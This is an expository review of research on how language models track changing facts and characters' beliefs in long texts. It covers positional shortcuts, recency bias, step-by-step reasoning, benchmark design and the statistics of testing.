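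Training may matter as much as design. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, argue that the U-shape is an adaptation to text that sometimes requires a model to recall things from anywhere and sometimes requires mainly what came last. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and the other was to recall only the last one to seven words.

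Two versions of GPT-2 trained on both tasks remembered the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. Llama 3.2 1B recalled almost everything but tended to start recalling from either end. Models trained only on recalling whole lists started at the beginning, although the task treated every position equally. T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions, didn't favour any starting point, which suggests that left-to-right processing contributes to the preference for early text.

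Salvatore and colleagues link the preference for early context to attention sinks, which are early tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. Disrupting layers that had strong sinks made the models worse at recalling whole lists, but not at recalling the last few words. Recall often worsened across the whole list, so the sinks apparently do more than improve recall of its beginning.

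These experiments show that a mixture of demands can produce a U-shape in very small models, but not that ordinary training text contains the same mixture. If training does shape the curve, further training should be able to change it. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that the open model Hunyuan-A13B at first had particular difficulty with facts 30% to 80% of the way through a long text, and that this difficulty shrank substantially as the model trained on more long texts.

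### How does a model find a fact?

It is harder to tell whether a model lost the right passage or chose the wrong one when it finds facts by their approximate position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question such as "Who loves pie?" Earlier research suggested that a model works out which pair the question is about, here the second, and then looks up the answer at that position.

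Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this in nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They copied each model's internal states between runs on different texts, designed so that each possible mechanism would lead to a different answer. In a text with 20 groups of linked words, position largely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers for groups in the middle. The models also relied on two other mechanisms, one that searches for the group containing the word in the question and one that points directly to the answer.

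Many of the remaining answers in the middle came from groups close to the right position. Such a model finds roughly the right place in the text but selects a neighbour. In a story, it would answer wrongly from a sentence next to the one it needs. StorySim's "kitchen" answers come from the sentence just before the right one, but that part of the story is near the beginning, where position should be a fairly reliable guide.

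A separate question is whether a model keeps an up-to-date record as it reads. If it did, old values would matter less, because each update would replace the one before. Tang, Zhao and colleagues looked for such a record in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026). They used texts that described seven boxes, then gave instructions to add, remove or move objects. Each text ended with an unfinished sentence about one box, such as "Box 1 contains the".

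Tang and colleagues trained probes on the model's state at that last word. In CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta, probes for the location of every object stayed below 30% accuracy on objects that the text mentioned (chance was about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90% (chance was about 50%). They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once the question is clear, rather than updating a picture of all the boxes as it reads. A model that works this way has to deal with every old version of a fact when it answers.

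The method can produce strange errors because, when an instruction removes an object, the model appears to mark the object as removed without firmly linking the removal to a box. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail if a hat was put in Box 3 and a later instruction was to remove it from Box 0. That instruction should have no effect, but CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3's contents in 84% of such cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark brought the hat back in 66% and 59% of those failures, respectively.

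When an object was removed from one box and later put into another, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out 62% of the time, compared with 1% for Llama 3.1 70B. A story in which Ana leaves the house and later comes back has a similar structure, and on this evidence the larger model would be much less likely to lose track of her.

### Do larger models fail in the same way?

Researchers need access to a model's internal activity to run probes or redirect attention, so all the internal evidence comes from open models. They can study the leading closed models only through their answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues and Tang and colleagues included models with 70 billion parameters or more. The evidence that models attend more to old values than to current ones comes only from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the training experiments with lists of nouns used models with about a billion or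 fewer.

Those answers suggest that larger models can handle more updates before they fail. On 50 lists with 64 old values each, GPT-4o made seven errors and the open model Qwen2.5-72B made eleven, each time giving an old value. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. Newer reasoning models have largely overcome this problem when only one variable changes.

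To challenge those models, Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations on 16 storage slots. Each operation that takes effect rotates the contents of two to four slots, and the log also contains cancelled operations and trial runs that change nothing. The task is to identify which item is now in a particular slot. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. When the models received a snapshot of the final contents instead of the log, both answered all 40 correctly.

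Of Opus's 22 failures, 9 were replies that ran out of room and 13 named an item that had once been in the slot. Those 13 don't show that the model preferred an old value, because almost any wrong answer would name an item that had once been there. Judging from an error that Guo and colleagues print, the contents of a slot change nearly 300 times during a log. With only 16 items in circulation, practically every item passes through every slot.

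The printed error looks more like a slip in a long calculation. Opus correctly traced the item backwards through 210 changes, then gave the wrong slot for its previous location at one operation. With nearly 300 steps per question, one slip in every 500 steps would be enough to explain Opus's 58% accuracy on the questions it finished. For at least the first 210 steps, Opus could find the right entries and did not choose older ones instead.

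Irrelevant operations seem to make such slips more likely. In four pilot logs, Sol got every answer wrong with the full history. It got all four right when Guo and colleagues removed the irrelevant operations but kept every step needed for the answer. They began a larger version of this test but ran out of credit with the provider after 18 of the 80 planned answers. All 18 were correct.

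## What would count as reasoning, and does step-by-step thinking supply it?

Claude Opus 4.8 correctly traced an item through 210 changes in a long log but still got the question wrong. A model that always gives Ana's last location gets many questions right without considering what Ben saw. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore poor evidence of whether a model reasons. Changing the story and seeing how the model's answers change is more useful. As a working definition, a model reasons about a story if its answer depends on the events that determine the right one, so that it changes when an edit to the story should change it and stays the same otherwise.

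In the story of Ana and Ben, adding a visit from the postman should not change the answer, "garden". If Ben watches Ana go on from the garden to the shed, the answer should become "shed". *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applies a similar standard to maths word problems, where a model's answer should depend on the numbers and operations rather than the wording, and should change whenever the correct result does.

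Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, states both requirements mathematically. The first is that when a change to a text preserves its logic, the total variation distance between the model's predictions for the two versions should stay below a small limit. This distance is the amount of probability that moves from some answers to others. If the postman's visit lowers the probability of "garden" from 90% to 70% and raises that of "attic" from 10% to 30%, the distance is 0.2. The second requirement is that the model gives a high probability to the conclusion that follows from the text. A model that answered "garden" to every story would meet the first requirement perfectly but fail the second.

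Højer nevertheless denies that language models reason. On this view, passing such tests shows only that a model's predictions are stable, and what people call the model's reasoning is statistical inference from patterns in its training data.

### Must the model keep a record of the story?

On a stricter view, whether a model reasons depends on how it reaches its answers. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish between giving the same answers as people and using the same computation. They use the example of the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching the dot. They imagine an engineer who hears of the test and programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, so that the robot passes without recognising itself.

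For long stories, the stricter view would require an internal record of where everyone is and what they have seen. Hu and colleagues don't ask for exactly that, but the most demanding sense of theory of mind they describe involves a model of the world that links people's beliefs to their actions. They also concede that people may sometimes use lookup tables, for example to multiply. If so, human answers don't always come from the kind of computation the stricter view requires.

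Tests of answers alone can't establish whether a model is reasoning. *SIFT* (2026) includes a simple proof that two mechanisms that respond identically to every change in a test must receive the same score.

Some internal evidence does suggest that models keep a record of the story. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Llama 3 70B gave each character, container and drink an internal tag for whether it came first or second, and stored the matching tags together at the word for the drink. It used these tags to find the right drink when asked a question. When the researchers copied a tag from a story whose answer was "tea" into one whose answer was "coffee", the model answered "beer", the drink that the copied tag pointed to in the second story.

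The tags show that a model can use position without following a positional shortcut, because here it used the order of mention to find the right fact. But these stories had only two characters, no drink replaced an earlier one, and the main experiments covered only 80 cases that the model answered correctly. Tang and colleagues used texts in which the contents of boxes did change, and they found little sign of a complete, up-to-date picture. A model may store links between facts as it reads and work out the current state only when a question requires it. Whether that counts as a record depends on how strict the definition is.

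On a sceptical view, reasoning may be nothing more than a bundle of heuristics that works reliably. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) come close to this view in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Following Alan Turing, they treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, although they accept that erratic answers can show a lack of understanding. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found such a bundle in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, where several models do arithmetic with many neurons that each respond to a pattern in the numbers and promote matching answers. They contrast this with a robust algorithm, so they don't claim that reasoning is only a bundle of heuristics.

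How much the disagreement matters depends on the heuristics. If Ana makes 20 moves and Ben may or may not see each one, there are over a million possible patterns of what he saw, so a separate heuristic for each pattern is implausible. Heuristics that work on all of them would need to include something like "ignore the moves Ben missed and take the latest of the rest", which is hard to distinguish from tracking his belief. Under the working definition, that rule would count as reasoning, while a rule that fails as soon as Ana makes one more move would count as a shortcut.

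### Writing down the state

A model that writes before it answers can keep its record in the text it writes. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, tested how much this helps. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on 375 stories of 20 actions each, and tested them on 252 questions about other stories. In each story, four characters move between rooms, put objects in containers and tell each other things, sometimes while another character secretly watches.

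One version wrote out only the sentences that affected the answer. Another repeated every sentence and added the current state, including any beliefs relevant to the question. A third, the narrating version, also repeated every sentence but added only its immediate effect, such as who was now in the room.

| What the model wrote | Median length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Key sentences only | 38 | 69.4% |
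| Every sentence and its immediate effect | 648 | 43.8% |
| Every sentence and the current state | 852 | 86.6% |

The narrating version was a control for length, but it wrote only about three-quarters as much text as the state-tracking version. This difference is unlikely to explain the 43-point gap, since the version that wrote 38 tokens also did much better than the narrating one. Nadgir and colleagues also varied how often the model wrote the state. Accuracy fell steadily as the model wrote it less often, down to the level of a model that answered without any steps.

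Simple strategies would do about as well as two of the versions. About three-quarters of the generated questions have only two possible answers, and the rest ask for one of three rooms or containers. If the test had the same mix, random guessing would score about 46%, so the narrating version did no better than chance. In about 70% of the generated questions, the belief in question is true. A model that tracked the facts perfectly but ignored false beliefs would score about 70%, much like the version that wrote key sentences. To reach 86.6%, the state-tracking version must have answered at least 55% of the false-belief questions correctly.

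Training may explain part of the state-tracking version's advantage. It learned from examples that spelled out the relevant beliefs after every action, while the narrating version's examples gave the answer only at the end. Training a model on the full examples but making it answer without writing the state would show how much of the gain comes from the training examples.

Nadgir and colleagues attribute the benefit to how far back the model has to look. Once it has written down the current state, it can work out the next state from that line and the next sentence of the story. They represent this with a de Bruijn graph, in which each node is a run of c tokens and each link adds one more token. When c is small, the graph can have far fewer links than complete paths, so a model can learn the links from relatively few examples and combine them into new paths.

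An up-to-date state also makes recency bias harmless, because a model that copies the latest belief it wrote will be right. But if that belief is wrong, the error carries forward. Nadgir and colleagues demonstrated this with equations. A version that wrote the current equation after every step solved 97.3%, one that wrote only the operations solved 58.7%, and one that wrote no steps solved 56.4%. When they randomly replaced steps with valid but unhelpful operations at a rate of 20%, the version that wrote equations solved 333 of 1,000 problems and the version that wrote only operations solved 473.

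A running record also helped a much larger model with retrieval. In *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o 100 fictional student résumés and asked for the ten students from a particular university. They also asked for the one student whose grade average fell within a given range.

| Instruction | Ten matching students | One student by grade | Tokens written, average over tasks |
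|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 30% | 12 |
| Think step by step, without checking every item | 10% | 37% | 340 |
| Check every item | 20% | 100% | 1,500 |
| Check every item and keep a list of matches | 90% | 100% | 1,700 |

Checking every résumé was enough for GPT-4o to find one student. To find ten, it also needed the running list, which raised its accuracy from 20% to 90% while adding relatively little text. Without the list, it had to collect ten matches from a long series of yes-or-no judgments, which was much like the original task. Yu and colleagues conclude that such tasks require enough written steps, but their comparison covers only four instructions and one older model. It shows that the steps can help but doesn't establish that every model needs them. Similarly, GPT-4o did better on causal stories after it extracted a chain of events.

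### Do reasoning models do better on questions about beliefs?

The long chains of steps that reasoning models write don't necessarily include a useful record of the story. De Haan and colleagues compared Claude with its thinking turned on and off, and also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. All of them answered the first-order Sally-Anne questions perfectly. To test how robust the models were, de Haan and colleagues also changed details in simple belief stories, writing new variations because the models might have seen published ones in training. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it himself, so the label shouldn't mislead him.

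Across 14 questions of this kind, Claude earned 71% of the available points with thinking and 50% without. Part of that gap comes from half marks, which de Haan and colleagues gave when, for example, a model corrected itself after they asked why. They conclude that reasoning helps models find solutions they could already reach more reliably, rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind.

No model fully solved two of the variations. In one of them, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back into the room, he should be able to see the flower. Claude called the problem a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that Adu would look on the chest. This fails the working definition because the answer didn't change with a detail that should have mattered. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't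 picture the scene. Claude may also have applied a familiar story pattern. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the answer was wrong, because the story states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away.

A tendency to answer as if the character holds a false belief would also explain some scores that de Haan and colleagues took from earlier research on reworded Sally-Anne stories. In a true-belief question, the character knows about the change.

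| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

More reasoning effort left o3-mini's average unchanged but made it nearly perfect on questions about false beliefs and much worse on those about true ones. A model that assumed every character had missed the object being moved would show this pattern. Its wrong answers would often be the object's original location, which could look like reliance on early context even if the model had no preference for early text. o1's scores on lists of changing facts were also very uneven, but unlike o3-mini, it improved on true beliefs with more effort.

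*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often did worse than similar models without long reasoning. On the Hi-ToM benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9% and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.4%. OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest. The paper concludes that long deliberation hurts performance on complex questions about beliefs.

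The limit on reply length may be a simpler explanation. Gong and colleagues capped replies at 2,048 tokens wherever a model's settings allowed it. R1's errors were concentrated in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens at four or five characters each. Many of these replies may have reached the limit, as R1's did in StorySim. Stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%, which fits either explanation. R1 also improved, to 69.1%, when the questions no longer listed possible answers. Gong and colleagues argue that the list encouraged R1 to match options instead of working from the story, but comparing options also uses tokens.

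### Do the written steps show which rule the model used?

Writing out the state helps in these tests, but a long trace doesn't by itself show that a model tracked the state. The narrating model wrote hundreds of tokens about each story and still did no better than guessing. Even a trace that mentions the right events may be an explanation the model produced after settling on an answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point about short chains of arithmetic, where a consistent chain doesn't by itself show whether the model used the steps to reach its answer or had already settled on one.

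A model's answer can depend more or less closely on its steps, depending on what the model writes. Nadgir and colleagues studied models that solve equations. Under normal conditions, the version that wrote the current equation after every step never reached a correct answer through incorrect steps. In the version that wrote only the operations, 16.6% of correct answers followed incorrect steps.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested two small models on chains of two to six lookups among made-up facts. They replaced the model's internal activity at one written step with activity from a run in which that step had a different result. In Qwen3-4B, the final answer changed to match the new result 76.9% of the time, close to the 83% they got by altering the underlying fact in the same way. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68%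 for two lookups to 30% for six. Rewriting the step in the text, a more common test, gave higher rates for both models and may therefore overstate how much a model relies on what it wrote.

Readers can't easily tell which earlier steps a reasoning step depends on. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people read reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on school maths problems. For each of 50 sentences, they chose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

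One question was about the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence gave that distance, but removing it made no important difference, presumably because the problem also gave the distance. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model planned its next step instead of restating the distance. Levy and colleagues measured what shaped the next sentence, but that sentence may not have affected the final answer. Their result is good evidence that readers misjudge how a model's sentences depend on each other, but weaker evidence that readers can't tell which rule produced the answer.

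Suppose a model writes "Ben last saw Ana go to the garden" and answers "garden". If a tester changes "garden" to "shed" in that line and the model then answers "shed", the answer depends on the line. But the model may have written the original line by taking Ana's second-to-last location, without checking what Ben saw.

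## Which tests can separate a positional shortcut from reasoning?

Editing a line of a model's reasoning can show that the answer depends on that line, but not how the model arrived at the line. To find out whether the model considered what Ben saw, a tester has to edit the story. Several rules may give the same answer to any one version of the story, so the tester needs a set of versions on which their answers differ.

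### Moving one event, then two

The simplest test is to move one event in the story and change nothing else. The story's length, wording and number of facts stay the same, so they can't explain a change in accuracy.

Moving one event in a story changes its distance from both the question and other events. In StorySim's mislead-distance stories, placing the move to the attic later brings it closer to the question but further from the move to the garden. Recency bias should then lower accuracy, while less confusion between the two moves should raise it. The two effects may cancel out and leave a flat accuracy curve.

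Moving the garden sentence as well helps separate these effects. The percentages in the table below come from the earlier calculation for graded recency bias, in which an unbiased model would choose the garden 90% of the time. The last two columns show only whether accuracy should be relatively high or low.

| Garden sentence | Attic sentence | Graded recency bias | Confusion of nearby moves | Poor use of the middle |
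|---|---|---|---|---|
| step 11 | step 51 | 80% | low | high |
| step 11 | step 91 | 65% | high | high |
| step 51 | step 91 | 80% | low | low |

Ana and Ben have to stay put until they meet, because a later meeting would otherwise give them time to visit more rooms. Even then, the test can't detect a model that gives Ana's last location on a fixed share of the stories and tracks Ben on the rest, since it would score the same on all three layouts. The right answer also comes before the tempting wrong one in all three layouts, and the tester can reverse that only by changing the question or the order in which the story is told.

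### Asking opposite questions

The questions "Where does Ben think Ana is?" and "Where is Ana now?" have different answers for the same text, so no rule that ignores the question can get both right. The tester should therefore count how often the model answers both correctly. A model that always gives Ana's last location scores 50% across the two questions but gets 0% of the pairs right. A model that answers each question correctly half the time, independently at random, also scores 50% but gets about 25% of the pairs right.

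A model could still pass by using one rule for each question, such as giving Ana's last location for "now" and her second-to-last location for "think". A second story, in which Ben follows Ana to the garden and watches her go up to the attic, would catch this because the answer to both questions is then "attic". It would also catch a model that answers as if every character missed the latest move, as o3-mini seemed to do at high effort.

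### Retelling the story and replacing it with a snapshot

If the story opens with Ana in the attic and then goes back to the kitchen and the garden, the test separates a preference for late text from a tendency to report where Ana really is. But the garden is then both the last location in the text and the correct answer, so a model could get it right just by favouring late text, and this version can't show that a model tracks Ben's belief.

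Retelling a story can make it harder as well as different, because the reader has to use phrases such as "earlier that day" to work out the order of events. The reversed stories of Yamin and colleagues have the same problem. Testers can avoid it by reordering events that don't affect each other. If Cara enters the cellar and Dan enters the shed, with Ana and Ben elsewhere, the two sentences can be swapped without adding any time phrases, and every answer stays the same. A model that often changes its answer after such swaps, but does so less often when it reads the same text twice, is responding to something irrelevant.

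Replacing the history with a snapshot of the final state tests whether the model understands the question and the format. Guo and colleagues found that models which failed on long logs answered every question correctly from a snapshot, so their difficulty was in working through the history. The test doesn't show whether a model failed on the log because it missed an entry, chose an outdated one or made a mistake partway through.

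Snapshots are harder to write for questions about beliefs. "Ana is in the attic" leaves out what Ben knows, while "Ben thinks Ana is in the garden" states the answer. A list of what each character last saw is a reasonable compromise, because the model still has to find the right entry and apply it to the question.

A snapshot of current facts may also help for reasons unrelated to tracking. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) added one to six systems that store or search long conversations for a model. Accuracy on their benchmark rose by 32 to 67 percentage points. When they compared the snapshot with other added material of the same length and cost, they attributed only 15 to 32 of those points to the snapshot's structure.

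### Sorting errors by the rule that predicts them

A wrong answer is more informative if the tester knows beforehand which rule would produce it. Fan and colleagues built their benchmark, StateMemBench, on this principle. It contains 234 conversations, each spread over many sessions, in which facts and decisions change. One program finds the right answer by replaying every change. Other programs each apply a faulty rule, such as trusting the most recent mention or the most frequent value. A conversation works as a trap when at least one of these programs gives a different answer from the full replay.

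With this design, researchers don't have to guess afterwards why a model went wrong. Fan and colleagues had tried to identify the causes of errors on older benchmarks, using language models as judges. The judges often agreed on whether an answer relied on an outdated state, but hardly at all on the mechanism behind it.

StateMemBench also includes "anti-trap" conversations, in which an earlier decision still holds and only a model that updates too readily gets the answer wrong. Without these conversations, a model that discarded every earlier decision could appear to be reading carefully.

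The same kind of program can check a test before any model takes it. An early version of a deduction task in *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) would have failed this check, because the rule "answer true if the word in the question appears in the text" got all 800 items right without any deduction.

For the question about Ben's belief, three versions of Ana and Ben's story are enough to give each of these five rules a different set of answers:

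| Rule | Original story | Attic scene told first | Ben sees the attic move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track what Ben saw | garden | garden | attic |
| Ana's last location in the text | attic | garden | attic |
| Ana's true location | attic | attic | attic |
| Her second-to-last location in the text | garden | kitchen | garden |
| First place they shared | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen |

Real models are less consistent than these rules, so a tester has to decide how many matching errors count as evidence. Suppose a model reads 100 versions of the original story, set in a house with six rooms, and names a wrong room in 40. If each of the five wrong rooms were equally likely, about 8 of the 40 errors would name Ana's last location. Finding 24 such errors looks like very strong evidence of a shortcut, because a count that high would occur by chance only about once in 30 million tests.

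But an even spread over all five rooms is an unlikely alternative. A model that follows Ana but loses track of what Ben saw has no reason to name a room that she never entered. A fairer baseline therefore counts only the rooms she visited:

| Wrong rooms in the baseline | Expected at her last location | Chance of 24 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 8 | 1 in 30 million |
| The three she visited | 13.3 | 1 in 2,000 |
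| The two she visited | 20 | 1 in 7 |

In the basic story, Ana visits only the kitchen, the garden and the attic, so the last row applies and 24 errors are weak evidence. The tester can fix this by having Ana visit more rooms before she meets Ben. Mentioning every room equally often also helps, because a model that favours the room mentioned most often could otherwise look like one that favours the latest. Replies that name no room don't belong among the 40.

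Even with a clear excess at Ana's last location, the tester still needs the version that opens in the attic to identify the rule.

### Congruent and incongruent items

Sorting works only on wrong answers, but a shortcut can also produce right ones. Scoring congruent and incongruent items separately shows how much better a model does when the shortcut gives the right answer. An influential early example is HANS, a test from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). It was built for natural language inference, a task with much shorter texts in which a model reads one sentence and decides whether a second one follows from it.

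A model can correctly judge that "The actor advised the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer was advised by the actor" by using the rule that a second sentence follows from a first whenever all its words appear in the first. The rule fails when the first sentence is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the second is "The lawyer visited the doctors". In MNLI, a standard training set, the rule gave the right answer in 2,158 of the 2,419 cases that McCoy and colleagues counted for or against it, so training on MNLI did little to push a model toward a better rule.

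HANS contains 30,000 items, half of them congruent with this rule or one of two narrower ones. Four models that did well on MNLI's own test were almost always right on the congruent half. On the incongruent half, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although random guessing would give 50%. Their average over all of HANS would have been close to 50%, which could be mistaken for guessing.

A weakness of HANS is that the right answer is "yes" for every congruent item and "no" for every incongruent one, so a model that always answered "yes" would show the same pattern. The models are unlikely to do this in general, because they score well on MNLI. Stories with six rooms avoid the problem if the right room varies from story to story.

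Training on similar items largely removed the failure, but it could create a new shortcut. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT, the best of the four models, on MNLI and most types of HANS item. They left out the passive items in which the second sentence followed from the first. BERT then got none of the omitted items right, probably because every passive HANS item it had seen had the answer "no". Testers therefore can't rely on a fixed set of incongruent items once models may have trained on it.

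### How often does the model use the shortcut?

Suppose a model gets 90% of congruent stories and 60% of incongruent ones right. A simple mixture turns these scores into an estimate. The model reasons correctly on a share r of the stories, follows the shortcut on a share s and guesses among six rooms on the remaining share g. Reasoning is always right, the shortcut is right only on congruent stories, and guessing is right one time in six:

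congruent accuracy = r + s + g/6 = 0.90

incongruent accuracy = r + g/6 = 0.60

r + s + g = 1.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives s = 0.30. By the third line, r + s = 1 − g, so the first line becomes 1 − 5g/6 = 0.90, which gives g = 0.12 and r = 0.58. The model reasons on 58% of the stories, uses the shortcut on 30% and guesses on 12%.

This calculation assumes that congruent and incongruent stories are equally difficult apart from the shortcut, which may well be false. A reader needs to notice that Ben missed something if Ana goes on to the attic, but not if she stays in the garden. A model without any shortcut could reason correctly on 88% of the congruent stories and 52% of the incongruent ones, guess on the rest, and get the same scores.

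We can tell these models apart by their wrong answers. Each model gets 40 of 100 incongruent stories wrong. The model with the shortcut answers "attic" in 32 of them, 30 times because of the shortcut and twice by guessing, while the model without it answers "attic" in only 8. If a model answered "attic" 24 times, as in the earlier example, and its guesses were spread evenly over the six rooms, it would be using the shortcut on 20% of the stories. The shortcut would then explain 20 points of the 30-point gap between the scores, and the difference in difficulty would explain the other 10.

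McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to 95 people recruited online, who got 75% of the congruent items and 77% of the incongruent ones right. People found both halves hard, but about equally so, which means that difficulty for human readers doesn't explain why the models scored so differently on the two halves.

Getachew and Saparov asked 12 students to answer 50 StorySim questions each. The students averaged 96%, which shows that people can follow the stories. We can't tell from this result whether congruent stories are easier, because Ana makes a final move that Ben misses in every mislead-distance story, so all of them are incongruent with "last location". Adding stories in which Ana stays in the garden would provide congruent ones for comparison.

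### How many stories does a test need?

All these tests compare scores, and with 100 stories a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.098). If the estimated shortcut share of 30% came from 100 congruent and 100 incongruent stories, its margin of error would be about 11 points, so any share between 19% and 41% would be plausible.

To tell an accuracy of 50% from one of 60%, a tester needs nearly 400 stories in each condition:

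n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384.

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 100 stories per condition, the test has that chance only if the difference is about 20 points or more, so experiments of StorySim's size could easily miss a moderate recency bias.

Pairing the two versions of each story can reduce the number of stories needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question instead of by average score, and the same logic applies to two versions of one story. If moving the attic sentence turns a right answer into a wrong one in 15% of the stories and a wrong answer into a right one in 5%, the difference is again 10 points, but about 155 pairs are enough to detect it because stories whose results don't change add no noise.

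Asking more questions about the same story adds less information than asking about new stories, because a model that misreads a story may get every question about it wrong. With five questions on each of 100 stories and a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same story, the 500 answers carry about as much information as 167 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which describes evaluation software, reports that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated answers to the same item. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recent research found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, a stated margin of 10 points should be between 17 and 25.

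Some of the noise comes from the model itself. Getachew and Saparov ran most of their models with some randomness in word choice, so a model could answer the same story differently on a second try. Averaging several answers per story reduces this noise, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains, but it can't make up for having too few stories.

A null test checks the whole procedure by comparing two samples produced under identical conditions, where any difference must be noise. The tester can also run a program that follows the shortcut on exactly 30% of the stories and see whether the analysis recovers that figure.

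### StateBench

Ai2's *StateBench* (2026), a benchmark released in November, combines several of these ideas. It tests how well models track things that change over a long text. The announcement gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary a knife just before a murder. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) describes how the benchmark works.

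The problems come in four tiers, which differ in how much of the history the answer depends on. The examples here adapt them to Ana's story:

| Tier | Example | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | every sentence about Ana puts her in the kitchen | any one of those sentences, such as the first |
| Aperiodic | Ana enters the kitchen, then later the attic | the latest update |
| Soluble | Ana walks five doors further round a circular corridor | her starting point and every step since |
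| General finite | Ana and Ben swap places | the history of everyone involved |

The names come from algebra, where each update is a function that turns one state into another. In the aperiodic tier, repeating an update eventually stops changing the state, so for every update x there is a number n such that xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹. For example, entering the attic twice has the same effect as entering it once. Repeatedly swapping places keeps changing the state, because each swap reverses the one before.

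Petty and colleagues generate a problem for the hardest tier, then replace its updates to make versions for the other three tiers. The number of variables and the positions of the updates therefore stay the same across tiers. Problems have 2 to 16 variables and 8 to 64,000 updates.

A positional shortcut can solve the two easiest tiers. In the r-trivial tier, every update repeats the original value, so "give the first value" and "give the latest value" are both right. In the aperiodic tier, "give the latest value" is the correct method. A high score on these tiers therefore can't distinguish recency bias from careful tracking. In the two hardest tiers, the last value stated outright for a variable is often out of date because later steps or swaps have changed the variable.

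Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, four closed models released in September 2026, did well on the easy tiers. On the soluble and general finite tiers, their accuracy fell to chance as the problems grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

This fall needn't mean that the models switched to a shortcut. Suppose a model overlooks one sentence in a thousand, wherever it stands. In the aperiodic tier, it goes wrong only if it misses the latest update, so it is right about 99.9% of the time at any length. If Ana and Ben swap places n times, it is right only when it has missed an even number of swaps, which happens with probability

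(1 + 0.998ⁿ) ÷ 2.

Accuracy is 91% after 100 swaps and 57% after 1,000, and it approaches the 50% of random guessing as the number of swaps grows, even though the model has no preference for any position. Counting how often the wrong answers match the last value stated outright would show whether a model also relied on a shortcut.

Petty and colleagues measured how fragile the problems are as the share of steps at which changing a value could alter the final state. The median was 8% in the two easy tiers and about 75% in the two hard ones. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports a separate test in which a conventional program solved all 15 documents by matching the text of each swap and carrying it out. The program took about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 events.

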